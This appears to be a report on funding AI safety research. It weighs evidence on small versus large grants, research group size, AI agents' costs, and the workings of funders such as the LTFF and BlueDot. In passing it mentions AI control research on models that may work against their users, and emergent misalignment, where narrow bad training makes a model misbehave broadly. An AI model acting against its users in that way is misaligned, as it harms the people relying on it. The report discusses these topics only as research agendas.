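impact = *a* × *F*^*b*

where *F* is a researcher's funding over four years. If the exponent *b* is below 1, each extra dollar buys less than the one before, and many small grants do more good than a few large ones. If *b* is above 1, the reverse is true. They estimated it separately for each field and measure of impact.

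| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the best paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

An exponent of 0.40 means that doubling a grant raises the number of papers by about 32%. Eleven of the twelve exponents are below 1, which favours small grants. The evidence is weaker for total citations, where chance could explain why the exponents differ from 1 in all three fields.

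Fortin and Currie also compared one researcher with a double-sized grant to two with ordinary grants. On average, the single researcher's best paper got 14% fewer citations than the pair's best paper, and the pair produced 20% more highly cited papers. Researchers differ so much that funding a second person achieves more than doubling the first person's grant. Funding explained at most 28% of the variation between researchers. This is the best evidence here for hits-based giving, though a highly cited paper is a much smaller success than most AI safety donors have in mind.

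In biology and chemistry, the number of papers seemed not to rise with funding until a researcher had roughly $16,000 to $25,000 a year, although the sample was too small to be sure. Above that threshold, the number of papers rose roughly in proportion to funding, with exponents of 0.98 and 1.12. Researchers below it still published, presumably because their universities paid them and they could do some work without the grant.

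Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, studied new ideas, which matter more to someone hoping to start an agenda. They examined 182,810 grants in life science and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013. They called a standard keyword in the PubMed database of papers "emerging" in a given year if its use was growing faster than that of about 95% of the others. They counted the emerging keywords in each lead researcher's papers over the six years after a grant began.

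Researchers with larger grants produced more emerging keywords, but doubling the grant didn't double the number. The total number of keywords rose in proportion to total spending for grants of up to 5 million yen (about $50,000 at 100 yen to the dollar), and more slowly for larger ones. When Ohniwa and colleagues counted only keywords that were at least ten times as common a decade later, the average number per researcher fell once grants passed 50 million yen.

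They conclude that Japan should give small grants to many researchers, including those without outstanding records. But their method favours small grants in two ways. They counted only the lead researcher's papers, to keep co-investigators' work from distorting the comparison. Larger grants usually pay for more people, so this count misses some of the work those grants fund. They also credited each grant with everything the lead researcher published afterwards, including work that would have happened anyway.

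Suppose a researcher would publish ten papers without any grant, and each million yen adds one more. The researcher then publishes 12 papers with 2 million yen, or six per million, and 30 papers with 20 million yen, or 1.5 per million. The small grant looks four times as efficient, although every million yen bought one extra paper in both cases. The same problem affects Fortin and Currie's Canadian study. The kind of curve they used, fitted to these two invented points, has an exponent of 0.40, the same as they found for papers in animal biology.

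They also followed the same researchers over time and found that those whose grants grew did not publish more on average. This result is harder to explain away. The best predictor of a researcher's later impact was their earlier impact, regardless of changes in their funding. So extra money probably achieved little, at least for established researchers who already had some.

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on the subject, 19 of which compared grant size with results. In 17 of those, larger grants did no better, did worse or produced less per dollar above a certain size. In the other two, larger grants did better, but the researchers didn't check whether the advantage eventually shrank.

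The amount of funding at which returns start to diminish varies widely. At one of the US National Institutes of Health, a laboratory gained only modestly from funding above about $250,000 to $300,000, and results got worse above about $750,000. At another, which funds mental health research, returns on a project didn't start to diminish until about $4.5 million.

These results don't rule out a minimum. S-shaped returns also diminish past the steep part of the curve, so finding a ceiling at $750,000 doesn't show whether there is a floor at $50,000. Aagaard and colleagues think very small grants are inefficient too, though the funding needed for critical mass may not be very high. The review is therefore good evidence against giving one researcher a very large grant, but weak evidence for giving one $10,000. It also mostly covers North America and biomedicine, and its studies mostly measured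 papers and citations.

### A first $150,000 and a later $1 million

American energy grants provide a stronger test, because officials rank the applicants. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) used data on more than 4,500 small firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. A firm first applies for a Phase 1 grant, which in 2013 was up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to show that an idea is feasible. Winners can then apply for a Phase 2 grant of up to $1 million over two years.

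A typical Phase 1 competition has 11 applicants and one or two winners. The officials who rank the firms don't know how many will win, so firms just above the cut-off are much like those just below it. Howell could therefore treat the difference in their later results as the effect of the grant.

| Outcome | Effect of Phase 1 | Effect of Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by citations | +250%, from an average of 12 | +100%, from an average of 20 |
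| Employees | +19% | no clear effect |
| Payroll | +29% | no clear effect |
| Revenue | +15% | no clear effect |

At the maximum award sizes in 2013, Phase 1 grants produced about 20 citation-weighted patents per $100,000, and Phase 2 grants produced about two. Phase 1 grants also helped young firms more, and their effect on patents fell by 20% with each previous award a firm had won. This supports funding new recipients rather than repeatedly funding the same ones.

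Howell also measured follow-on funding. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an early version of the research, reports that a grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. About one winner in eleven therefore got venture capital because of the grant, or one for roughly every $1.7 million in grants. Counting every winner that later raised venture capital would have overstated the programme's successes by a factor of about two. The counts of follow-on funding for AI safety grants have no comparison group to correct for this.

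According to *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), grants had a stronger effect on firms that were short of money, and the effect probably did not come from certifying the firms' quality. This is some evidence against the idea that a small grant matters mainly as a signal to larger funders. But energy investors may rely less on other people's judgement than AI safety donors do.

The comparison between phases is less reliable than the Phase 1 results. Each competition had too few Phase 2 applicants to compare narrow winners with narrow losers, so Howell compared all winners with all losers. If the winners were better firms to begin with, Phase 2 did even less than the table suggests. But the Phase 1 figures include the benefit of any Phase 2 money the winners later received. And every Phase 2 applicant had already won Phase 1, so nobody tested whether $1 million would have worked better than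 $150,000 as a first grant.

Comparing winners with losers can also miss benefits to other firms. Cohen et al. (2026), in *America's Seed Fund*, describe evidence that the Energy Department's awards stimulate related innovation elsewhere. If some losing firms learned from the winners, the true effect was larger than Howell's estimate.

These grants resemble the larger awards that the Transformative AI Fund expects to make, in size and purpose. But the recipients were companies, some of which could spare one or two employees for two months to write the application. An AI safety grantee starting alone has no such staff, and no patents or profits to attract an investor. The results are also weak evidence about the effects of a $3,200 Rapid Grant.

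### How many people make a useful group

A funder deciding whether six researchers should work together needs evidence about group size rather than grant size. In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, Kenna and Berche (2010) used the grades that British expert panels gave to university research in 2008. They counted everyone a university submitted in one subject as a group. In most subjects, larger groups got better grades per person up to a certain size, after which extra members made much less difference.

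Larger research groups may do better work because their members have more colleagues to talk to. A group of *N* people contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of possible conversations per person rises with each new member. Eventually the group becomes too large for everyone to work with everyone else, and it splits into smaller ones.

Kenna and Berche define critical mass as half the group size at which output per person levels off. Above critical mass, a new researcher does more for the subject by joining the group than by joining a very large one. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person's output is 20 plus twice the size of the group until the group reaches 12 people, and then stays at 44. Critical mass is then six. Someone who joins a group of eight produces 38 and raises the output of the other eight by 2 each, adding 54 in total, while someone who joins a group of 12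 or more adds 44.

| Group size | Output per person | Total output | Gain from one more person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 78 | 34 |
| 6 | 32 | 192 | 46 |
| 8 | 36 | 288 | 54 |
| 12 | 44 | 528 | 44 |
| 24 | 44 | 1,056 | 44 |

A newcomer adds less to the group of three than to the group of 24, but more to the group of six or eight than to either. Four groups of three produce 312 units in total, while the same 12 people in one group produce 528. A group of three is therefore inefficient but far from useless. Critical mass in this sense is much milder than the threshold in the first section's example, below which a project produced nothing. Output per person stops rising beyond 12 people, since two groups of 12 produce as much as one of 24.

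The estimates of critical mass differ widely between subjects.

| Subject | Critical mass, in people |
|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 2 or fewer |
| Applied mathematics | 6 |
| Philosophy and theology | 9–10 |
| Physics | 13 |
| Medical sciences | 20 |
| Computer science | 6, 16 or 25 |

Computer science has three estimates because three curves fitted the data about equally well. Kenna and Berche think the field combines several kinds of research with different working habits. AI safety probably does too. Much of agent foundations is closer to mathematics, while experiments on large models need engineers as well as theorists.

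*Statistics of statisticians* (2011) applied the same model to British statistics groups and found that quality stopped rising with size at about 18 people. Only five of the 29 groups in the main analysis were larger than that. In applied mathematics, quality levelled off at 12 or 13 people, and even the highest estimate for computer science was 49. A plan for 40 to 80 people, like Resolution's, therefore needs a justification other than better conversation among colleagues, such as shared security.

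Size may not cause quality, since a good department can attract more money and staff, which would produce the same pattern. Kenna and Berche reject this as the main explanation because quality would then keep rising with size instead of levelling off. But a university's budget and student numbers limit how large a good department can grow. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later paper on the same model, acknowledges that multiple citation analyses found no evidence for the traditional idea of a critical mass below which research is poor.

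Members of a university department may also work on unrelated problems. Some of a large department's advantage could come from sharing teaching and administration, which independent AI safety researchers mostly don't have to do. Still, several studies that Aagaard and colleagues reviewed also favour small and medium-sized teams, averaging about five to eight people. At the rate of the $32,000 regrant for three months' work, a team of that size would cost between $640,000 and $1 million a year in pay alone. No single small grant could cover that, but several could if the recipients worked together as a team.

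### What changes without a university salary

The possible threshold in the Canadian data, $16,000 to $25,000 a year, was on top of a professor's salary. An independent researcher with no other income would also need to cover living costs, which are $128,000 a year at the regrant's rate of pay. The total would be about $144,000 to $153,000 a year, which is roughly the largest grant that counts as small here.

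The Japanese grants differ in the same way. They can pay for assistants but not for the lead researcher, and a typical grant, of up to 5 million yen, now lasts three to five years. $50,000 supports an AI safety researcher with no other income for less than five months.

The science-funding evidence therefore applies fairly well to small grants for people whom somebody else already pays and supervises, such as a doctoral student who needs computing time. Joshua Clymer's $1,500 grant was of this kind in size and purpose. A few thousand dollars can be very productive when everything else the research needs is already in place. The evidence offers much less support for stipends to people working alone, because a stipend has to cover living costs before it pays for any research.

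They can also miss a threshold that comes later, such as the engineering that Resolution thinks alignment theory needs before it can change how models are trained. Some results need equipment that no collection of small grants would buy. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* mentions telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers when it sets out the case for concentrating money. The obvious equivalent in AI safety is training a large model from scratch, though many experiments can use existing models.

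### How many people work on each AI safety agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the most useful public source on the size of AI safety agendas. It covers more than 70 and gives rough staff estimates for many of them. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that the field had about 600 full-time technical staff, though one commenter thought it had missed dozens of organisations. If those 600 people were divided evenly among the agendas, with each working on only one, each agenda would have about eight people, often with different employers.

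The numbers are very uneven. The table covers 22 agendas on model behaviour, training data and the insides of neural networks, and leaves out theory and evaluations. It groups the agendas by the top of Arb's range for each, and the last column uses the middle of each range.

| Highest staff estimate | Agendas | Outputs listed for 2025 | Outputs per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or fewer | 7 | 45 | 0.39 |
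| 40–50 | 8 | 90 | 0.37 |
| 70 or more | 7 | 124 | 0.21 |

If Arb's ranges are right, only one of the 22 agendas certainly had ten people or fewer. That agenda studies whether stories about AI in a model's training data change how the model behaves. But for 13 of the 22, the range starts at ten or lower. For AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work safely from a model that may be working against its users, the range is five to 50. So it is unclear whether most agendas are smaller than the groups Kenna and Berche recommend or much larger.

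The smaller agendas have nearly twice as many listed outputs per person as the largest ones. This doesn't suggest a minimum size, but outputs per person is a crude measure. Companies do much of the work on the largest agendas and don't publish all of it, and Arb selected outputs rather than counting everything. Its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. A commenter on the original *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* pointed out that one entry listed three real pieces of work under titles that seemed to be invented.

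A better test is whether small agendas have produced anything that others use. Emergent misalignment is a promising case. Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways. Arb describes the agenda as new and estimates that 10 to 50 people work on it. Arb's review lists 17 outputs, including OpenAI's research into what happens inside the affected models, so a leading company took up the question while few people were working on it. But Coefficient Giving had provided more than $1 million, so this is evidence for small agendas and not for small grants.

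Control is another example. Arb's list of people and organisations working on it includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, even though the agenda may have had only a few dozen staff. Redwood Research, one of the main groups involved, is now very far from a small grantee by the standards of nonprofits in this field.

Sparse autoencoders have a closer connection to small grants. The LTFF gave Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham about $76,000 between them in 2023, when Anthropic was also developing the method. By 2025 Arb estimated that 50 to 100 people were working on it, and listed 44 outputs, more than for any other agenda in the table. That year, DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results on practical tasks and gave the method a lower priority. So an agenda can start with very few people, grow well past any plausible critical mass,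 and still be of doubtful use.

The 2025 staff estimates also can't show how large an agenda had to be before it became useful, because agendas attract more people after they succeed. Emergent misalignment would have had fewer staff if its first result had been dull. Finding a threshold would require data on how many people worked on each agenda, and for how long, before its first important result, including agendas that never had one.

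### Whether AI agents lower the minimum

All of these studies describe research in which people did nearly all the work. AI agents can now write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so one person can do some of what used to need a team. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

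According to the same report, the median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, $50,000 would cover about 21 days of AI use, with nothing left for salary. The table adds a salary at the regrant's rate, which is $512 a day for 250 working days a year. The last column shows how much more the researcher would have to get done each day for the grant to achieve as much as it would without AI.

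| AI use per day | Total cost per day | Working days that $50,000 lasts | Speed-up needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $512 | 98 | – |
| $100 | $612 | 82 | 1.2 times |
| $500 | $1,012 | 49 | 2 times |
| $2,400 | $2,912 | 17 | 5.7 times |

A researcher who spends $100 a day needs to become only 20% faster, which seems easy for work that is mostly programming. One who spends as much as the median OpenAI researcher has to work nearly six times as fast, and the success rates on short tasks don't show whether anyone can achieve that.

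Few grantees need to spend that much. OpenAI develops and sells these models, so the list price probably overstates what its researchers' usage costs the company. Its researchers may also run larger experiments than most grantees would attempt. Someone proving theorems about agents might spend a small fraction of $2,400, while someone running hundreds of experiments could need more and would also have to pay for computing.

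AI agents may therefore reduce the minimum number of people a project needs but raise the minimum amount of money. Suppose a project used to need four people for a year, at $512,000 in pay. One person who uses $2,400 of AI a day costs $728,000 a year, including pay, and would have to finish within about eight and a half months to cost less than the team. At $500 of AI a day, one person could take the full year for $253,000, about half as much as the team. Either way, the founder avoids recruiting and managing three colleagues, which may be the harder part for someone with a new idea and no organisation.

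But agents replace some parts of a colleague's work better than others. In Kenna and Berche's model, people gain from a group by talking to one another, and nobody has yet shown how much of that benefit comes from talking to an AI agent. Someone also has to catch the agent's mistakes. An experienced researcher can often do that alone, but a newcomer on a first grant may not be able to, and has no colleague nearby to ask.

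Agents also help researchers at companies. If each of them can use $2,400 of AI a day, a grantee with $50,000 is unlikely to keep up on the same question, even if the grantee is faster than a whole team would have been in 2023. Independent researchers kept up with Anthropic on sparse autoencoders that year, but a pair with the same budget today would probably do better on a problem that no company is working on, where a slower start matters less.

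## What it takes to make hundreds of small grants

A funder that makes many small grants has to read every application, including the ones it rejects, pay people before they take other jobs, and raise more money for the next applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had trouble with all three, though not all at once.

### How the LTFF slowed down and closed

In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263. Bergal (2023), the fund's departing chair, discusses this growth in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Bergal had replaced three application rounds a year with rolling applications, and thinks this brought in good projects that other funders never saw. But the managers still gave the fund only three to ten hours a week, and they could no longer plan around a busy stretch in each round. The median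 reply took 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few people waited far longer.

The managers also stopped discussing most grants. Usually one of them examined an application and Bergal gave it a second look, so the fund had become what Bergal called a "solitary grantmaking machine". Bergal had no particular reason to think the choices had got worse. But if the other managers never read about a project, a fund can hardly choose to back one that a single manager loves and the rest doubt.

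The LTFF then ran short of money. Open Philanthropy had provided about 45% of its funding in 2022, and both wanted to reduce that share. *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) expressed the hope that small projects would then depend less on a single funder and that people would feel freer to disagree with it. But FTX had recently collapsed, and by July 2023 the LTFF had just under $1 million in reserve, enough for about a month of grants. It had already raised its bar for funding to a level that would have excluded 28% of its earlier 2022 grants. It now put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the new bar. One April applicant reported sending two emails over four months without a reply.

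The shortage of money also slowed the fund down. Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, explains that managers were holding good applications until donations arrived, or trying to place them with other funders. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that the website still promised an answer within eight weeks. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, replied that people made similar complaints about other funders. Zhang agreed with the critic that the fund was failing at the basics.

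Other open calls have run into the same problem with money. The European AI Fund planned a rolling call with three deadlines but spent the whole budget at the first, according to its *What we learnt from the Ecosystem Grants Programme open call*. The organisers of grantmaking.ai, the public database of projects, gave away $1 million in July 2026 and hoped to continue at about $1 million a month, but by 1 November they had not announced a second round.

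The LTFF's last decline looks different, because a lack of money was probably not the main cause. Its recorded grants fell to 20 in 2025, but according to Manifund it still had about $3.7 million when it closed in August 2026, three times the value of its recorded 2025 grants. The fall in grants may be smaller than it looks, because the public database leaves out private grants and adds some others late.

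Parikh's reasons for closing the fund suggest that its managers had too little time for it. They had other work, and the grants he liked best, such as those to individuals and companies, were legally awkward and took a disproportionate amount of time. He found himself considering a narrower range of grants to suit the charity's operations. He thought the charity's caution was reasonable but didn't want to keep working within it.

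Legal work of this sort probably costs about as much for a $10,000 grant as for a $200,000 one, so it is proportionally most expensive for small grants to individuals. The Transformative AI Fund belongs to the same charity and can make the same kinds of grants. The charity says it is improving its processes.

### What it costs to choose

EA Funds has paid its part-time grantmakers about $60 an hour. One LTFF manager estimated that interviews and reference checks for an applicant nobody knows add at least five hours, and often ten. The manager expected that the average grant would do more harm than good without those checks.

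The LTFF can't have checked most people that thoroughly. An estimate in Zhang's discussion put its staffing at about 1.5 full-time equivalents for some 250 grants a year. If a full-time person works 1,750 hours a year, that is 10.5 hours per grant. Ten hours on each successful applicant would have left almost no time to read the rejected applications.

The grantmaking.ai round illustrates how much work a more competitive round can take. It offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 and funded 33, with a mean grant of about $30,300. If a fund with the same ratios spent one hour on every application and another ten on each endorsed application, it would spend about 45 hours per grant made. These hours are hypothetical, not grantmaking.ai's actual review times.

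| Review | Hours per grant made | Cost at $60 an hour | Share of a $10,000 grant | Share of a $1M grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF's average | 10.5 | $630 | 6.3% | 0.06% |
| One hour each, ten more if endorsed | 45 | $2,700 | 27% | 0.27% |
| Ten times as long | 450 | $27,000 | 270% | 2.7% |

A funder can investigate a $1 million grant ten times as thoroughly and still spend under 3% of the money on it, but the same investigation of a $10,000 grant would cost more than the grant itself. The table leaves out office costs, payment and legal checks, which take up a larger share of a smaller grant.

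Applicants' time can be worth even more. The grantmaking.ai round had nearly 18 applicants for each grant. If each spent a day applying, their time would be worth about $9,000 per grant at the rate of the $32,000 regrant for three months' work. That is almost as much as a $10,000 grant. If the form took 15 minutes, like the one for BlueDot's Rapid Grants, their time would be worth about $280 per grant.

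So very small grants only make sense with short forms and quick decisions, even though quick decisions let more bad projects through. Ten more hours of checking costs $600. For an average Rapid Grant of about $3,200, that is worth paying only if the check would stop at least 19% of the grants that would otherwise go ahead. For a $1 million grant, it would need to stop only one in about 1,700. This assumes that a bad grant does no damage beyond wasting money. If the LTFF manager was right about harm, even small grants need more checking than this calculation implies.

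When BlueDot raised its limit for Rapid Grants to $10,000, *We've given out $50,000 in Rapid Grants* said that staff might hold a call for requests above $5,000. Staff initially looked for projects already under way that were held up by a specific cost. Those criteria make it easy to judge a request for $2,000 of computing time, but not a half-formed research agenda. BlueDot has since widened the programme to include people exploring a new direction, whose requests are harder to assess in a few minutes.

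Too little reviewing time can also lead a funder to reject good projects. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) reports that the blogger Scott Alexander funded 42 of 654 applications and turned some down because he couldn't evaluate them in enough depth. A funder who does this will tend to choose projects that are easy to understand over unusual agendas, which rarely are.

AI could make the first reading much cheaper. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a research funder's trial in which ranking a pool of proposals cost about $200 with AI and about $3,000 by the usual process. Stanford Impact Labs receives a little over 70 proposals a year, so the saving is roughly $40 each. In a test on more than 200 past applications, the AI system did about as well as generalist reviewers at identifying the ones that had won funding. But a system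 that matches past decisions may repeat past mistakes, including rejecting odd projects. AI also makes applications easier to write, and Coefficient Giving already filters out apparently AI-generated submissions to Project Tailwind, its call for founders.

### Full-time staff or part-time experts

Bergal blamed the LTFF's delays largely on its reliance on people with other jobs and no manager to hold them to deadlines. A former fund manager, replying to Bergal, wanted the fund to hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise. The existing managers had a fair amount of power but little training or supervision, and they moved money mainly within their own social circles. The former manager thought more people could do the job well than the fund had considered.

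EA Funds has roughly followed this advice by appointing a full-time head of the Transformative AI Fund. Parikh, who advises the new fund, agrees that dedicated staff are better at getting through many small grants. But he thinks a shortage of evaluator hours is a smaller obstacle than failing to notice important things that others have underrated. He doubts that full-time grantmaking is a good way to develop the understanding needed to notice them.

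Oliver Habryka went further in a 2026 conversation with Chen, saying he doesn't believe in professional grantmaking as a specialism because grantmakers don't get to experience the work they fund. He thought it had worked at Coefficient Giving when many of its staff were also researchers who published their ideas, but he believed this was no longer the case.

The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Answering 900 applicants on time requires dedicated hours, while recognising an important but unfashionable agenda requires knowledge of the field. The LTFF's slow replies are good evidence that part-time staff struggle to answer applicants on time. There is no comparable evidence on whether they are better at recognising such agendas, because nobody has compared the results of grants chosen by part-time and full-time staff.

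At Manifund, regrantors choose the projects, and the equivalent of about two full-time staff run the platform and make payments. Between January and 1 November 2026, about 167 projects received a total of $7.05 million through it. But regrantors don't have to answer everyone who applies, so this arrangement can't replace an open call.

It is too soon to judge the Transformative AI Fund. On 1 November the fund gave its reply time as six to eight weeks and warned of longer waits on its form. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* also says it is too early to know what full-time leadership will change.

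### Where applicants get a quick answer

| Programme | Time to a decision |
|---|---|
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | 29 days (median) |
| Transformative AI Fund, November 2026 | 6–8 weeks, or longer for now |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | about 5 days on average |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | 12 days on average |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | about 4 weeks |
| Coefficient's former career programme | 6 weeks (target) |

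BlueDot is much faster than the others, even for career grants averaging about $63,000. It doesn't publish the number of applications, so outsiders can't tell how selective it is. In November it was awarding about eight Rapid Grants a day. If it accepted one in three, its staff were deciding on about 24 applications a day. A full-time team can do that, particularly when many applicants have taken BlueDot's courses, but it can't spend ten hours on each application.

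A quick decision also doesn't guarantee quick payment. One person who applied to Lightspeed Grants in 2023 was approved within a week but was still waiting for the money two months later. BlueDot pays Rapid Grants as a lump sum after any required checks, and asks for a short report within 60 days of the end of the work.

BlueDot's takeover of Coefficient Giving's career programme in September 2026 should mean faster answers for people moving into AI safety. Some will lose out, though, because BlueDot can't send money to China or India, whereas Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* accepted applicants from any country. Coefficient also looked for people who couldn't find enough money elsewhere, or could get it only with serious restrictions. According to *Career Transition Grants*, BlueDot will consider people who could make the move without its help, but wants to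 know what funding would change, such as letting them start sooner. That should help more people, but the money will probably make less difference to each of them.

### Living on short grants

Even researchers with strong records often have to apply for money every year. Carey, in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, argues for grants of two to five years. Some applicants have never been refused a grant, but reapplying still takes up their time and the evaluators'. Carey thinks grantmakers may overlook how much job security matters, especially to people raising children, because most grantmakers have it themselves.

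A research agenda takes years, and a researcher on six-month grants needs five renewals to work on one for three years. If each renewal has a 90% chance of success, the chance of getting all five is 59%. With one-year grants, the researcher needs only two renewals, and the chance of getting both is 81%.

Gaps between grants make this worse. Suppose a researcher finishes a six-month grant, applies for another and waits 54 days, the LTFF's mean wait. Over several grants, that researcher will spend nearly a quarter of the time unpaid. Applying 54 days before the money runs out avoids the gap, but leaves only about four months to produce results for the application.

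University researchers usually get longer grants. *In Research, Time is as Important as Money* reports that 80% of the 5,467 main research project grants that the US National Institutes of Health made in 2015 lasted four or five years. Professors asked to compare hypothetical grants would give up only about $40,000 to $50,000 for an extra year. But professors already have salaries, and someone who pays rent from a grant would presumably value the extra year more.

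Short grants let researchers and funders drop weak ideas sooner, which staged funding depends on. That is a good reason to keep a first grant short, but a poor one for making someone with several years of good results reapply every twelve months. Funders also need reliable donors before they can promise money for several years. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to the new GTR AI Safety Fund, which supports individuals as well as organisations. Some of its grants can run for several years.

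Grantees can also lose money they were expecting. Habryka told Chen that in 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) blocked speculation grants to advocacy organisations after about 25 groups had been led to expect them. He guessed this held up $3 million to $10 million. In October SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, the agent foundations researcher, three days after announcing it. According to Manifund, SFF said it had found some of his public statements objectionable. He had already received a speculation grant. A person or small group that relies on one funder can lose most of its income within days.

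Pay gives people another reason to leave independent work. In 2023 the LTFF commonly offered new grantees about 70% of what it thought they could earn in industry. A laboratory can offer full industry pay, along with colleagues, computing and a permanent contract. Anthropic apparently hired some of the LTFF's sparse autoencoder researchers, and Joseph Bloom went to the UK's AI Security Institute. Nobody seems to have surveyed how many grantees leave because of job insecurity and how many leave because an employer offers a better place to do the same research.

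All four past recipients profiled by Coefficient Giving used career grants to move into an institution. Bryce Cai, for example, planned to spend several months on introductory projects in technical AI safety. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then offered him an internship, which led to a permanent job evaluating what AI systems can do in biology. He estimates that the move would otherwise have taken several months longer. Alexandra Souly studied for a master's degree and later joined the AI Security Institute, where she has helped test advanced models before their release. Coefficient chose these cases because they went well, and career grants can only lead to jobs like these while organisations are hiring.

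### Whether later money keeps pace

First grants have become far more common. BlueDot had made 27 grants before 2026, and by 23 November it had made 1,473. SFF made 115 in its 2026 main round, and Coefficient's two relevant funds listed 232 for 2025, so on these figures BlueDot makes about four times as many grants as the two larger funders combined.

That ratio overstates the gap, because someone who gets $800 for a conference doesn't need a second grant. BlueDot's 19 Seed Grants and the 33 grants from grantmaking.ai are more like initial funding for new projects. If half of those 52 recipients deserved another $500,000 each, the cost would be $13 million. On 1 November Lightcone Commons expected its first round alone to pay out about $45 million, so in 2026 there was probably enough money to keep funding the best new projects.

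Finding promising people among the Rapid Grants is harder. If 5% of the 1,359 grants went to people who should get a full year's pay, supporting those 68 people at the regrant's rate would cost about $8.7 million, more than twice what Manifund expects the Transformative AI Fund to give in 2026. Identifying them by spending half an hour on each completion report would take about 680 hours, less than five months of one person's working time. BlueDot could do this most easily because it already collects the reports.

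BlueDot introduces Seed Grant recipients to larger funders. It also runs a five-day incubator, whose first 50 participants have raised more than $10 million in outside funding. That is encouraging, but one or two large deals could account for most of the money. Most of BlueDot's grants are less than a year old, so it is too early for a useful count of how many lead to something larger.

Most of the money from large funders isn't open to general applications. Six of the 13 funders in Manifund's November 2026 table accept them, and those six expected to give about $142 million that year, less than 8% of the roughly $1.85 billion total. Coefficient has open calls, but only for particular kinds of work. Several other large funders find grantees themselves and discourage or ignore unsolicited proposals.

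These arrangements suit founders better than researchers who want to continue their current work. Someone with a promising first result can ask Project Tailwind for at least $200,000 to found an organisation, but has fewer options for spending two or three more years on the same agenda, alone or with one colleague. BlueDot's Seed Grants last at most a year, and the Transformative AI Fund is mainly for new projects. That leaves SFF, Lightcone Commons, the GTR fund or a regrantor who happens to know the work.
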